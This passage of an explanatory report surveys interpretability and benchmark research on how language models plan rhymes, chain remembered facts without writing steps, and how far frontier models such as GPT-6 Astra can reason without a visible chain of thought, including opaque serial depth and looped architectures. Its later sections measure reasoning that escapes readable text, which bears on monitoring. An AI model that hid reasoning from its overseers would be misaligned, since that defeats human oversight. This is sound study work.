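| Maar and colleagues | Steering at either position changes the rhyme, and the words before it lead there more often than chance | 23 models from 1B to 32B, 10 rhyme families | Planning is universal |
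| Ma and Rui | Patching the line break redirects the rhyme | 14 models up to 70B, 5 pairs of lines | Only Gemma 3 27B uses the line break |
| Nainani and colleagues | Suppressing a feature for a later word removes that word and changes both the next token and others before it | Gemma 2 2B, one couplet for the poetry test | Planning is not universal |

Much of the apparent conflict between "universal" and "only one model" comes from the position tested. Maar and colleagues count a model if steering works at the last word, and Ma and Rui's own data also support an effect there in nearly every model. In both studies, the line break has little influence in most models. Ma and Rui's headline result applies only to the models they tested, which didn't include Gemma 2 or Claude.

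A model can plan a rhyme without storing it at the line break. It could keep the rhyme at the last word of the first line, attend to it throughout the second line, and choose each word accordingly. However, an activation at that last word that affects the rhyme might represent only the word's sound. The dispute over whether planning is universal therefore depends mainly on how much the middle of the second line prepares for its ending. The regeneration tests show some preparation in every model, but they don't show that small models plan a whole line in advance.

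"Emerges with scale" summarizes all of Hanna and Ameisen's experiments, but the evidence is stronger for "an" than for couplets. In the couplet tests, they mostly did not find backward planning even in the 14-billion-parameter model, although the results for larger models moved in the expected direction. Nainani and colleagues use a strict definition, which makes a negative result more likely. It requires a feature that promotes the later word itself, so a model that represents only a rhyme sound might not qualify.

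Jacopin also objects to comparing steering results across models, because the steering vectors differ in length by more than a factor of ten, from about 4 in Llama 3.2 1B to 116 in Gemma 2 2B. Multiplying them all by 1.5 therefore changes some models much more than others. In his replication on Llama 3.2 3B, steering stopped the model from rhyming in half of the cases where it would otherwise have rhymed. Part of the difference in length may reflect larger activations in some models, and Jacopin used a fixed layer, while Maar and colleagues searched for the best one. The objection doesn't affect the main finding about the line break, because patching has no multiplier and gives the same contrast between Gemma 3 27B and the other large models.

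### Why parameter count doesn't explain the shift

Llama 3.1 70B has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma 3 27B, more layers (80 compared with 62) and wider vectors (8,192 entries compared with 5,376). Yet neither patching nor steering at the line break changes its rhymes. The much smaller Gemma 2 9B does respond to steering there. This comparison combines two studies, but both steered with differences between average activations and a multiplier of 1.5. The response to steering at the line break therefore doesn't simply appear once a model exceeds some number of parameters.

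Size still seems to matter among similar models. In Gemma 3, the effect of patching the line break rises from 0% at 12 billion parameters to 67% at 27 billion. In Gemma 2, patching has no detectable effect on the 2-billion-parameter model, while the 9-billion model responds strongly to steering. If both patterns hold, the mechanism appeared at a smaller size in Gemma 2 than in Gemma 3, though the same company developed both.

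Neither tokenization nor instruction tuning explains why only some models use the line break to plan a rhyme. In Ma and Rui's prompts, the first line ends with a comma, which Qwen and Llama combine with the line break into one token, while Gemma keeps the two separate. But the smaller Gemma 3 models split the text the same way as the 27-billion-parameter model and don't use the line break. Maar and colleagues also used first lines without a final comma, and steering at the line break still had little effect in Qwen and Llama. Instruction tuning can't be necessary, because the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B also respond to steering at the line break.

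That leaves differences in training data, architecture and training method, and nobody has varied these separately. Chance may also play a part, because each of these models comes from a single training run. A second run of Gemma 3 27B might keep the rhyme at the last word, as Llama 3.1 70B does.

The change in Gemma 3 is abrupt in the sense that patching at the line break had no measurable effect at 12 billion parameters and a large one at 27 billion. However, Gemma 3 has no model between those sizes, and no one has published a test of snapshots from training, so the effect could have grown gradually over that range. Information about the rhyme at the line break did increase steadily across the smaller Gemma 3 models, before patching there had any effect, and in hindsight this looks like a precursor. But Llama 3.1 70B contains the same information and doesn't use it, so finding it in a small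 model wouldn't have shown that a larger one would start to rely on the line break.

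## Combining two remembered facts without writing out the steps

Some tasks require an intermediate result that the model never writes. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model can recall that Stevie Wonder sang the song and that his mother was called Lula. Wonder's name is the intermediate result, and it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Each step of fact retrieval is called a hop, and the unstated intermediate answer, here Stevie Wonder, is called the bridge entity. A model that writes out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, can first write "Stevie Wonder" and then answer a one-hop question about his mother. A model that has to answer at once must either make both hops in a single pass through its layers or have memorised the whole answer, so a correct reply doesn't show that it made any hops.

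### From the song to the singer to the mother

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, traced two-hop questions through six models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. On the "Superstition" prompt, the circuit they describe would work like this:

1. In the early layers, the model looks up the singer at the last token of "Superstition". The vector there comes to represent Stevie Wonder.
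2. In the middle layers, attention heads copy this information to the last token of the prompt, "is".
3. In the later layers, the model looks up Wonder's mother at "is" and raises the score for "Lula". The MLPs contribute more to this than attention does.

To find the bridge entity, the researchers took a vector from the model as it processed the question and inserted it into a different prompt that leads the model to describe whatever entity the vector represents. If the model then describes Stevie Wonder, the vector represented him in a form the model itself can use, which an ordinary probe can't show.

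LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, is typical. Among questions the model answered correctly, this method recovered the bridge entity from the end of the first hop in 49% of cases, first around layer 8 on average. It recovered the final answer from the last token in 71% of cases, around layer 17. Biran and colleagues also looked for information passing between the two positions, for example by blocking attention between them and checking whether the answer changed. At least one of their tests detected it in 78–97% of correct cases, depending on the model. Where the method didn't detect a bridge entity, it may have missed it, or the model may have reached the answer another way.

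### Why the second fact must be in a later layer

A transformer runs each token through its layers once, in order. Suppose a model can look up the singer of "Superstition" only in layer 20 and Stevie Wonder's mother only in layer 10. By the time the model has identified Wonder, the computation has passed layer 10. Later tokens also go through layer 10, but they can copy that result from the earlier position only after layer 20. The model could therefore answer each question separately and still fail to name the mother of the singer of "Superstition". A written chain of thought removes the problem, because "Stevie Wonder" becomes part of the input and passes through layer 10.

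Biran and colleagues tested this on questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer both halves. They copied the activation at one token from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same token, then continued the computation from there. With this "back-patching", the earlier layers can use a result that was originally computed too late for them. It produced the right answer in 32–66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token.

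A question counted as repaired if back-patching worked for any one pair of a later and an earlier layer, and a 40-layer model has 780 such pairs. Some successes may therefore be questions the model almost answered correctly, which a random disturbance would also have corrected. But the pattern across layers fits the explanation, since back-patching at the last token in LLaMA 2 13B worked best when it moved activations from upper layers to lower ones.

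The timing of the first hop is weaker evidence. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared around layer 9 in correct cases and layer 12 in failures. Four of the six models showed such a delay, though in one it was tiny. The other two showed a slight difference in the opposite direction.

### The first hop improves with size

The best-known early result on model size comes from *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024). The paper tests three LLaMA 2 models on 45,595 prompts of 52 types and measures each of the two reasoning steps, or hops, separately.

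To test the first hop, the researchers compared "the singer of 'Superstition'" with a description of someone else, such as "the singer of 'Thriller'". They converted the activation at the end of each description into scores for possible next tokens and checked whether "Stevie" scored higher after the first description. In a second version, they kept the song but changed the relation, as in "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'".

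For the second hop, they nudged the activation $h$ in the direction that most increases the model's recall of the bridge entity:

$$\hat h = h + \alpha \nabla_h R(h)$$

Here $R(h)$ is the log probability of the first token of the entity's name, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the nudge. If the model uses the bridge entity, its predictions should move closer to the ones it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

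The table gives the percentage of prompts that moved in the expected direction, at the best layer for each model. Chance is 50%.

| Parameters | First hop, other song | First hop, other relation | Second hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 71% | 63% | 64% |
| 13B | 72% | 64% | 65% |
| 70B | 78% | 76% | 61% |

The first hop improves with model size, mostly between 13 and 70 billion parameters, but the second does not. From the smallest model to the largest, the number of question types on which the first hop worked more than 80% of the time rose from 18 to 34 in the test that changed the song. For the second hop, the number fell from 10 to 5.

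Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues report the full pathway in more than 80% of prompts for some types. On questions about national anthems, for example, the 13-billion-parameter model reached 82% and the 70-billion-parameter model 66–68%. The researchers counted a type as strong if both hops worked in at least 64% of prompts (80% of 80%). By this standard, up to 12 of the 52 types were strong in the largest model.

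These tests record only the direction of a change, so a positive result on the second hop could mean that the bridge entity determines the answer or barely affects it. The nudge also acts on a single layer, so the method may miss a second hop that is spread over several. The flat result therefore doesn't show that larger models are no better at the second hop, but it is evidence against the whole circuit appearing somewhere between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

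### Shortcuts that inflate the scores

A model can answer many two-hop questions without recalling either of the two facts. Asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", for example, it may link the song directly to Yoko Ono, because pages about the song often mention her, without retrieving John Lennon as the performer. It may also guess a common answer. Larger models memorise more text, so their scores could rise even if their reasoning doesn't improve.

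Biran and colleagues removed the questions that a model could answer from an incomplete version, such as "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is", which were about 10–14% of the total. But a model might have memorised an answer that it can recall only when given the complete question, and this filter would miss that.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* A typical question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States, which a model could easily guess for an American actress. They excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in the training text, and questions that a model could answer by guessing or from part of the prompt.

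Researchers measured how often models correctly answered two-hop questions without written steps, counting only questions for which the model knew both separate facts. The best models reached 80% when the bridge entity, the intermediate answer that links the two facts, was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. The bridge entity was also detectable inside the models more often for the types of question they answered well, which suggests that the successes came from the two-hop circuit.

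The difference between countries and years is hard to explain by model size, since the same models do well with countries and badly with years. Training text probably matters more. It contains many facts about France, such as its capital and its president, and many others to which France is the answer. Years are often answers too, but fewer texts give facts about a particular year.

### Teaching models about people who don't exist

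No filter can fully rule out memorised answers, because nobody can reliably search a training corpus for every indirect statement of a fact. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024, revised 2025) avoided this problem in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". Then they asked the models which city Russ's spouse was born in.

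There were 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 of them, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, the training data included only the separate facts, in up to 30 wordings.

On these 243, the models recalled the separate facts well and could usually combine them in a written chain of thought. Without a chain of thought, they did no better than chance. In the two models whose probabilities the researchers could measure, the right city was no more likely than a random one from the test. This is stronger evidence that the models lack the ability than a score of zero would be, because a model could score zero and still give the right answer a slightly higher probability.

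To combine two facts, the model needs them stored in the right order across its layers, but the right order doesn't seem to be enough. If order were the only obstacle and each fact were in one random layer, the order would be right about half the time, and accuracy should be near 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the order by training the first facts into roughly the first 12 of Llama's 32 layers and the second facts into the next 12, but the model still stayed close to chance. This training also weakened its recall of the separate facts, so the test isn't entirely clean. In another attempt, they rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity in layer 10. It learned to do so for the training questions but not for new ones.

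The models did better when both invented facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The same-document result is ambiguous, because a model trained on a document containing both "Russ" and "Showing" can associate them directly.

The clearest success came from joining an invented fact to a real one. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, has Scala as her favourite programming language. They then asked who created her favourite language, which the model could answer only by also recalling from its original training that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and answered about 20% of the questions that required both. So it combined the facts in roughly three out of ten cases where it could recall both. No text could have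 linked an invented person to Odersky, so an 8-billion-parameter model must be able to combine two separately learned facts.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the failures come from a mismatch between two roles of the bridge entity. "Hay" is an output when the model learns whom Russ married but an input when it learns where Hay was born, and fine-tuning may never connect the two representations. Scala appeared in both roles throughout the original training, which might be why it works as a bridge, but the experiments don't test this and the researchers don't explain the difference.

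### Learning each fact twice

Because of the layer order, a model that can answer any two-step question would also have to store every fact twice, in an earlier layer and in a later one. For example, answering "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" requires facts about bosses in a later layer, while answering "Who is Bob's boss's mother?" requires them in an earlier one.

Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, tested this at EleutherAI by measuring how much information small transformers had stored. Earlier work had found that a fully trained transformer can store about 2 bits of facts per parameter. If there are $N$ people and $R$ relations, each linking a person to another chosen at random, one copy of the facts takes about

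$$N R \log_2 N$$

bits. Two copies take twice as much, and memorising every two-hop answer separately takes $R$ times as much. For 1,000 people and 17 relations, this gives:

| Method | Information | Parameters at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact once | 0.17 million bits | 85,000 |
| Each fact twice | 0.34 million bits | 170,000 |
| Every two-hop answer separately | 2.9 million bits | 1.4 million |

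Johnston and colleagues trained models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on data of this kind. The amount of information the models stored was most consistent with two copies of the facts without a chain of thought, and one copy with it. These measurements are imprecise, since the models stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter on single facts.

The models' errors give more direct support. Every fact appeared in training as a question on its own. But a model could use a fact as the first hop only if it had seen that fact as the first hop of some other two-hop question, and the same was true of the second hop. A model with one shared store of facts wouldn't have this restriction. (The Scala result doesn't quite fit, because Llama used invented facts as first hops after seeing them only on their own.)

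The probes recovered the bridge entity no better from models that combined facts than from models that had memorised the answers. Someone using only probes could have concluded that none of these models had the two-hop circuit.

The data can also keep a small model from developing the circuit. When Johnston and colleagues reduced the number of relations from 17 to 4, some small models memorised two-hop answers one by one until they had no capacity left, and never learned to combine facts, though doing so would have improved their scores. A larger model might have enough spare capacity to develop the circuit anyway. The circuit would then seem to require a certain size, even though the small model failed only because it memorised answers first.

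### A circuit that forms long after the training data are learned

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, watched the circuit form in an eight-layer transformer. They trained it on single facts about 2,000 invented entities and on some of the two-hop facts that follow from them. After about 14,000 training steps, it had learned nearly all its training examples but had never answered more than 9.2% of new two-hop questions correctly. In another case of grokking, its accuracy on new questions kept improving and approached 100% after roughly 50 times as many steps.

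In the finished circuit, the layers up to layer 5 retrieve the bridge entity and the upper layers retrieve the answer. When the model had just learned its training data, the bridge entity was already readable in layer 5, but changing the activation there had very little effect on the answer. This effect grew over the long period of training that followed, as the upper layers acquired their own copy of the facts. The first hop was thus a precursor of the full circuit, and a probe would have detected it well before it had much effect on the answer.

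Wang and colleagues explain the delay by comparing how much each solution has to store. With $A$ single facts and $\varphi$ two-hop training examples per single fact, a model that memorises everything stores $(1+\varphi)A$ facts, while the circuit needs at most $2A$. In the run described above, $\varphi$ was 7.2, so memorising took about four times as much storage as the circuit. Weight decay favours the circuit because it needs less storage, but this effect is slow.

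If this is right, a higher ratio should speed up the change, and it did. With $\varphi = 18$, the model answered 96.7% of new questions correctly before it had finished learning its training data, so the long delay disappeared. Adding more entities at a fixed ratio did not have this effect. Larger models needed fewer training steps but otherwise behaved the same.

The need for a second copy also explains one of the model's failures. Wang and colleagues left 5% of the single facts out of all two-hop training examples. The model memorized these facts but couldn't combine them even after 2 million training steps, because it had never been rewarded for storing them in the upper layers.

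### More hops need more layers and far more data

With three or four hops, the model needs a further lookup for each additional fact. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 on questions such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?" The larger of their two datasets has 500 people and 20 relations. They increased the number of training questions in steps until a model answered more than 80% of new ones:

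| Hops | Training questions | Share of all possible questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 13% |

Each extra hop multiplied the number of questions needed by ten. On the smaller dataset, with 10 relations, the number rose by factors of about five and four. Yao and colleagues describe this as exponential growth, which is plausible because the number of possible combinations of relations also grows exponentially. When they allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, the four-hop task needed no more than the original 20,000 questions. The exact rate is uncertain because it is based on three data points, and they didn't look for the smallest number of questions that would be enough for two hops.

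Accuracy rose abruptly with more training data. The model got 6.3% of new four-hop questions right when trained on 1 million of them, and all of them right when trained on 2 million. The architecture and parameter count were the same in both runs, but a researcher who compared only the accuracy of the two trained models might have assumed that the second was much larger.

The order of the questions made a large difference too. When the model was trained on two-hop questions first, with three-hop and then four-hop questions added later, it needed 100,000 four-hop questions instead of 2 million. Mixing all three types from the start helped much less. In the staged version, the lookup for the first hop formed early, and the lookups for later hops built on it.

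Activation patching showed that the four-hop model identified the intermediate people in order as it moved through its layers. Changing the first person had the most effect in the first layer, changing the second mainly in layers two and three, and changing the others in deeper layers. The number of layers therefore limits how many hops a model can make in this way.

Yao and colleagues also proved a lower bound on depth. The proof resembles the one for induction heads. Alice knows the relations and Bob knows only the starting person. The relations come first in the question, so Alice can process them without knowing who that person is, and she then sends Bob what the attention heads would have copied. Her message must be long enough to distinguish all the ways in which the relations can combine. For $k$ hops, this gives

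$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $p$ the bits per number, $d$ the width of the vectors and $H$ the number of heads. The proof assumes that the starting person doesn't affect where the heads attend, and it applies to the hardest sets of relations.

The bound is very loose for real models. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 heads and a width of 768, so with 16 bits per number the denominator is about 1.2 million, and a single layer would satisfy the bound for any realistic number of hops. The evidence that practical models need more layers for more hops comes instead from the patching results and the layer-order argument.

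### Dallas and Austin in Claude and Gemma

Lindsey and colleagues found the best-known two-hop circuit in a commercial model in the same study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that described the "rabbit" couplet. They gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento", which shows that the model used the bridge entity. Balesni and colleagues point out that Haiku also has shortcut circuits that operate alongside this one, so even a confirmed two-hop circuit may not produce the answer alone.

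Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer*, a public tool for exploring such circuits, includes a graph of the same prompt in Gemma 2 2B. This is the small model in which researchers found no use of the line break to plan a rhyme, but on this task it seems to have more in common with Claude. In layer 13, Neuronpedia lists a feature that raises the scores for "Texas", "Dallas" and "Austin" together, which could serve as the middle step. The feature could also reflect a general association among Texan words, which would lead from Dallas to Austin without a second hop. The resemblance to Claude's circuit is therefore suggestive, and it takes a swap like the one from Texas to California to distinguish the two possibilities. The graph is also coarser than Claude's, with about 16,000 features per layer compared with 30 million for the whole of Haiku.

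Models other than Gemma also provide evidence against a mechanism that is new in large models. Llama 3 8B combined an invented fact with a real one, and transformers the size of GPT-2 or smaller learned to combine two facts when trained on suitable data. These small models had far fewer facts to store and many more practice questions per fact than a model trained on ordinary text, so they show that a small transformer can contain the circuit, but not that ordinary training would produce it.

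Larger models seem to use the circuit for more questions, and Balesni and colleagues see signs that the gap between answering at once and writing out the steps narrows with scale. Layers, parameters and training length usually grow together, and each could contribute. More layers leave more room for a second lookup after the first, more parameters leave more room for second copies of facts, and longer training exposes the model to more facts in both roles. Yang, Kassner and colleagues provide some evidence for the effect of training. They saw two-hop answers emerge during the pretraining of OLMo 7B, an open model with public training snapshots, while the number of layers and parameters stayed the same.

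## Longer chains of hidden reasoning in frontier models

Some commercial models now seem able to link three or more remembered facts without writing out the steps. Their developers keep the weights private, so outside researchers can count correct answers but can't look for the circuit that produces them.

### Questions that are hard to guess

A set of questions from January 2026 allows a comparison that goes back to GPT-4. Most of the questions use one fact to produce a number, and that number to select the next fact. One asks for the state flower of the US state that was number X to join the union, where X is the age at which Alexander Pushkin died. The model has to make three hops:

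1. Pushkin died at 37.
2. The 37th state was Nebraska.
3. Nebraska's state flower is the goldenrod.

The reply must consist of the flower alone. Any other words before it count as an error, so the model can't write "Nebraska" first.

Each type of question has so many possible answers that a model that always gave the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time, and the same is true of the intermediate results. The facts in a question are also unrelated, so the training text is unlikely to link Pushkin with goldenrod directly. But Claude Opus 4.5 got 96.8% of the questions right when it could reason in writing, so they aren't obscure.

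Without a chain of thought, the scores were much lower:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions, and GPT-4 did no better than guessing on three-hop questions. Progress wasn't steady, since Opus 4 did better than the newer Opus 4.5. The scores also depend on which facts the questions use. With more familiar facts, Opus 4's two-hop score rose to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell to 53%.

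The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts with filler tokens, which carry no information about the answer. After each question, the prompt counted from 1 to 300 before the model replied. Without the counting, Opus 4 got 17% on two hops and 5% on three, and Gemini 3 Pro got 46% and 18%. Repeating the question several times instead of counting helped about as much. The model processes the extra tokens in parallel within each layer, so they allow more computation but not a longer sequence of steps.

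The Gemini scores are less certain than the others because Google doesn't let users switch off that model's reasoning. The tester accessed Gemini through a service called OpenRouter, wrote the start of each reply for it, and marked the reply wrong if any reasoning came back. If OpenRouter sometimes failed to pass the reasoning on, the scores are too high. The tester put the chance of a large overestimate at slightly under 10%. Gemini scored near chance on four hops, which is evidence against a large overestimate, since hidden written reasoning should have helped there too.

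Another experiment suggests that recall is harder for these models than following a chain. The prompt included a table of the possible facts for each hop, so Opus 4.5 had to look them up in the text rather than recall them. When the prompt also repeated the question and the tables, Opus 4.5 answered two-hop and three-hop questions perfectly and four-hop questions correctly more than 75% of the time. Its layers can therefore carry out at least four steps in sequence. The result fits the layer-order constraint on remembered facts, because a fact in the prompt doesn't have to be stored in a layer after the previous lookup.

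### From hops to minutes

A no-CoT time horizon expresses hidden reasoning in human time. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which a model succeeds half the time without a chain of thought. Gould and colleagues estimated it for frontier models in *Think Fast* (2026), using benchmarks that range from arithmetic to chess and hacking. Their method fits a curve of the form

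$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^s}$$

where $p(t)$ is the success rate, corrected for guessing, on tasks that take people time $t$. The horizon is $h$, and $s$ sets how steeply success falls on longer tasks.

The horizon doubled about once a year until April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3.0 minutes, with a 95% interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up from the same project, cites the earlier forecast of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

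The project also compared open-weight models. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the horizon doubled with about 1.3 times as many layers. If that held generally, doubling the layers would multiply the horizon by about six. The comparison had several confounders, and the exact figure is uncertain. Deeper models usually also have more parameters and more training, so the longer horizon isn't due to layers alone.

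### The half-hour figure for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and reports soon credited it with a no-CoT horizon of 30 minutes. The figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, and applies only to mathematics. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* reports that, without writing out a chain of thought, Astra solved half of the problems that take people about 30 minutes, and that its horizon was almost eight times that of the next best model. The AI newsletter Transformer describes the lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, as an order of magnitude.

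OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cites the AISI result and adds that Astra can do many more tasks without a chain of thought than earlier models could. These include tasks where it must immediately answer with a number, so it cannot reason in its answer.

On the broader *Think Fast* suite, Astra scored too high for a precise estimate of its horizon, reaching at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. For the 31 that require a short answer, the fitted curve was almost flat ($s = 0.28$), with success falling from 80% on one-minute tasks to 50% on tasks of two and a half hours. Because the curve is so flat, a change of five percentage points in the success rate near the middle roughly doubles or halves the horizon.

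The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This reduced the estimate from 150 minutes to 19, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. They consider 15 to 40 minutes most likely. One commenter objected that Astra might well solve half of the tasks that take two to four hours. On this view, Astra has no well-defined horizon, and if it did, the data would show only that the horizon was probably above 8 minutes.

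The interval for GPT-5.5 contains the whole range suggested for Astra, so the horizons alone don't prove a jump. Scores on the same benchmarks are better evidence:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder version) | 1% | 55% |
| Chained lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
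| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

Astra did at least as well on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, but the gains are uneven. Its overall horizon is 30 minutes, but its horizon on individual benchmarks ranges from about 15 seconds for KenKen, an arithmetic puzzle on a grid, to 2.6 hours for one of the monitoring tasks.

The chained-lookup result is the closest to multi-hop reasoning. Astra followed chains of up to ten links without error. The suite lists this task under abstract reasoning, so the links are probably given in the prompt rather than recalled from memory.

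### Tracing a river to an element

The mathematics result could partly reflect problems that Astra had seen in training. Rohan Subramani suspected this, so in September 2026 he tested Astra and Sol on questions he had mostly made up himself. He told the models to give the final answer on their first token, and OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for every reply.

His longest example starts from Albert Einstein's birth city. The model has to find the longest river through it, the national capital farthest downstream on that river and the inventor after whom that capital's airport is named. It then has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. Subramani made shorter versions by supplying some of the intermediate answers:

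| Starting point | Steps left | Astra | Sol | Samples per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |

Subramani concluded that Astra can manage about four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. Astra did at least as well as Sol on each of his 24 prompts.

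Subramani describes the tests as unsystematic, and he chose the examples in the table because they were instructive. The 540 samples per model repeat only 24 questions, so each percentage shows how reliably a model answers one question. The four versions also share an answer, so a model that tended to guess the right element would score well on all of them. Because a surname has a limited range of lengths, Astra's 20% on the longest version could be guesswork. But a fixed tendency to guess wouldn't explain why its score rises as the chain gets shorter. Astra may still have skipped some steps, although Subramani thinks this unlikely for most of the questions.

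He estimates that, apart from the puzzles, people who knew the facts could answer the questions Astra got wrong in less than two minutes. So a model with a 30-minute horizon in mathematics can still fail at much quicker tasks that need several facts in sequence.

In terms of scores, Astra improved on an ability that earlier models had in a weaker form. Sol sometimes answered the three-step question, and Gemini 3 Pro had answered about a third of the three-hop questions in the January test.

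No comparable scores seem to be public for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Such tests are hard to run on current models. OpenAI has no plans to offer a setting that turns Astra's reasoning off, and Subramani suspects it's hard to stop Claude models from reasoning at all.

### Running the same layers twice

Shortly before Astra's release, the news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI had built it as a looped transformer. Such a model sends each token through the same layers several times before it predicts the next token. The report compared Astra's design to one that Geiping and colleagues published in 2025, in which the first layers turn the token into a vector $e$, and a shared block of layers $R$ then updates a second vector $s$ repeatedly:

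$$s_{i+1} = R(e, s_i)$$

The repetition happens separately for each token. Later tokens can use earlier ones only through attention, as in any transformer.

A second pass would help with remembered facts because it brings the result of a late lookup back to the early layers. A model that identifies Stevie Wonder only in layer 20 could look up his mother in layer 10 on the second pass, without needing another copy of that fact in a later layer. In the back-patching experiments on ordinary models, researchers moved such results back to earlier layers by hand.

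A toy calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a question needs $n$ facts in sequence, and that the model stores each in a single layer chosen at random. With one pass, the layers must be in the right order, which has probability $1/n!$. The model needs an extra pass each time the next fact is in an earlier layer than the last one. The chance that it can link all the facts is then:

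| Facts | One pass | Two passes | Three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 17% | 83% | 100% |
| 4 | 4% | 50% | 96% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 23% | 78% |

Adding layers wouldn't change the one-pass column unless the model used them to store more copies of the facts. Real models often store facts across several layers and more than once, so the percentages aren't predictions. But they show how a second pass could help more with this task than the same number of new layers.

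Subramani favours this kind of explanation. He suggests that looping gives a model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers and lets it carry back far more information than a written token could hold.

The gains from looping may be limited. The repeated layers share their weights, so a 32-layer block used twice can't learn as many different computations as 64 separate layers. For this reason, *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* expects an extra loop to extend the time horizon less than the same number of new layers would. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, calls looping a tiny architectural tweak. He points to Nanbeige 4.2, an open-weight looped model whose developers found that two passes gave the best trade-off and that further passes brought barely any gains. Geiping and colleagues, by contrast, trained their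 model with an average of 32 loops and ran it with up to 64.

### How many steps fit between readable words

Opaque serial depth measures how many steps a model can compute in sequence without producing anything readable. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed it, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has worked out a version for comparing architectures. It breaks the computation into simple operations that each combine two numbers, then takes the longest path that doesn't pass through readable text. For a standard transformer, the result is roughly

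$$D = L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 17\big)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the width of the vectors and $n$ the length of the text. The brackets round up to a whole number.

For Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, the depth on a text of 131,072 tokens is $80 \times (52 + 17 + 17) = 6{,}880$. Doubling the width would give each layer about four times as many parameters but increase the depth by only 5%. Doubling the number of layers, or running every layer twice, would double the depth. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to this kind of depth. A written chain of thought doesn't increase it, because every written token ends the hidden path.

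Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, used a similar idea to respond to the report about Astra. In a statement reproduced in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, he said the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". From this, the post guesses that Astra uses three or four loops of a model somewhat shallower than GPT-4.

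Depth alone would therefore make Astra at most modestly better than GPT-4 at hidden reasoning, but the difference in their results is large. GPT-4 answered fewer than one in ten two-hop questions in the January test, while Astra usually got through four or five steps in Subramani's, though the two tests used different questions. Depth sets an upper limit on sequential computation, and GPT-4 probably used far less than its depth allowed.

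Depth could explain more of the increase in time horizon when Astra is compared with Sol. Pachocki's statement would allow Sol to have half of GPT-4's depth and Astra to have twice GPT-4's, a fourfold difference. By the rough relation from open-weight models, an eightfold increase in the time horizon would need only about 2.2 times as many layers. OpenAI hasn't published either model's depth, so we can't rule out a large contribution from depth based on the statement.

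### Two explanations for Astra's gain

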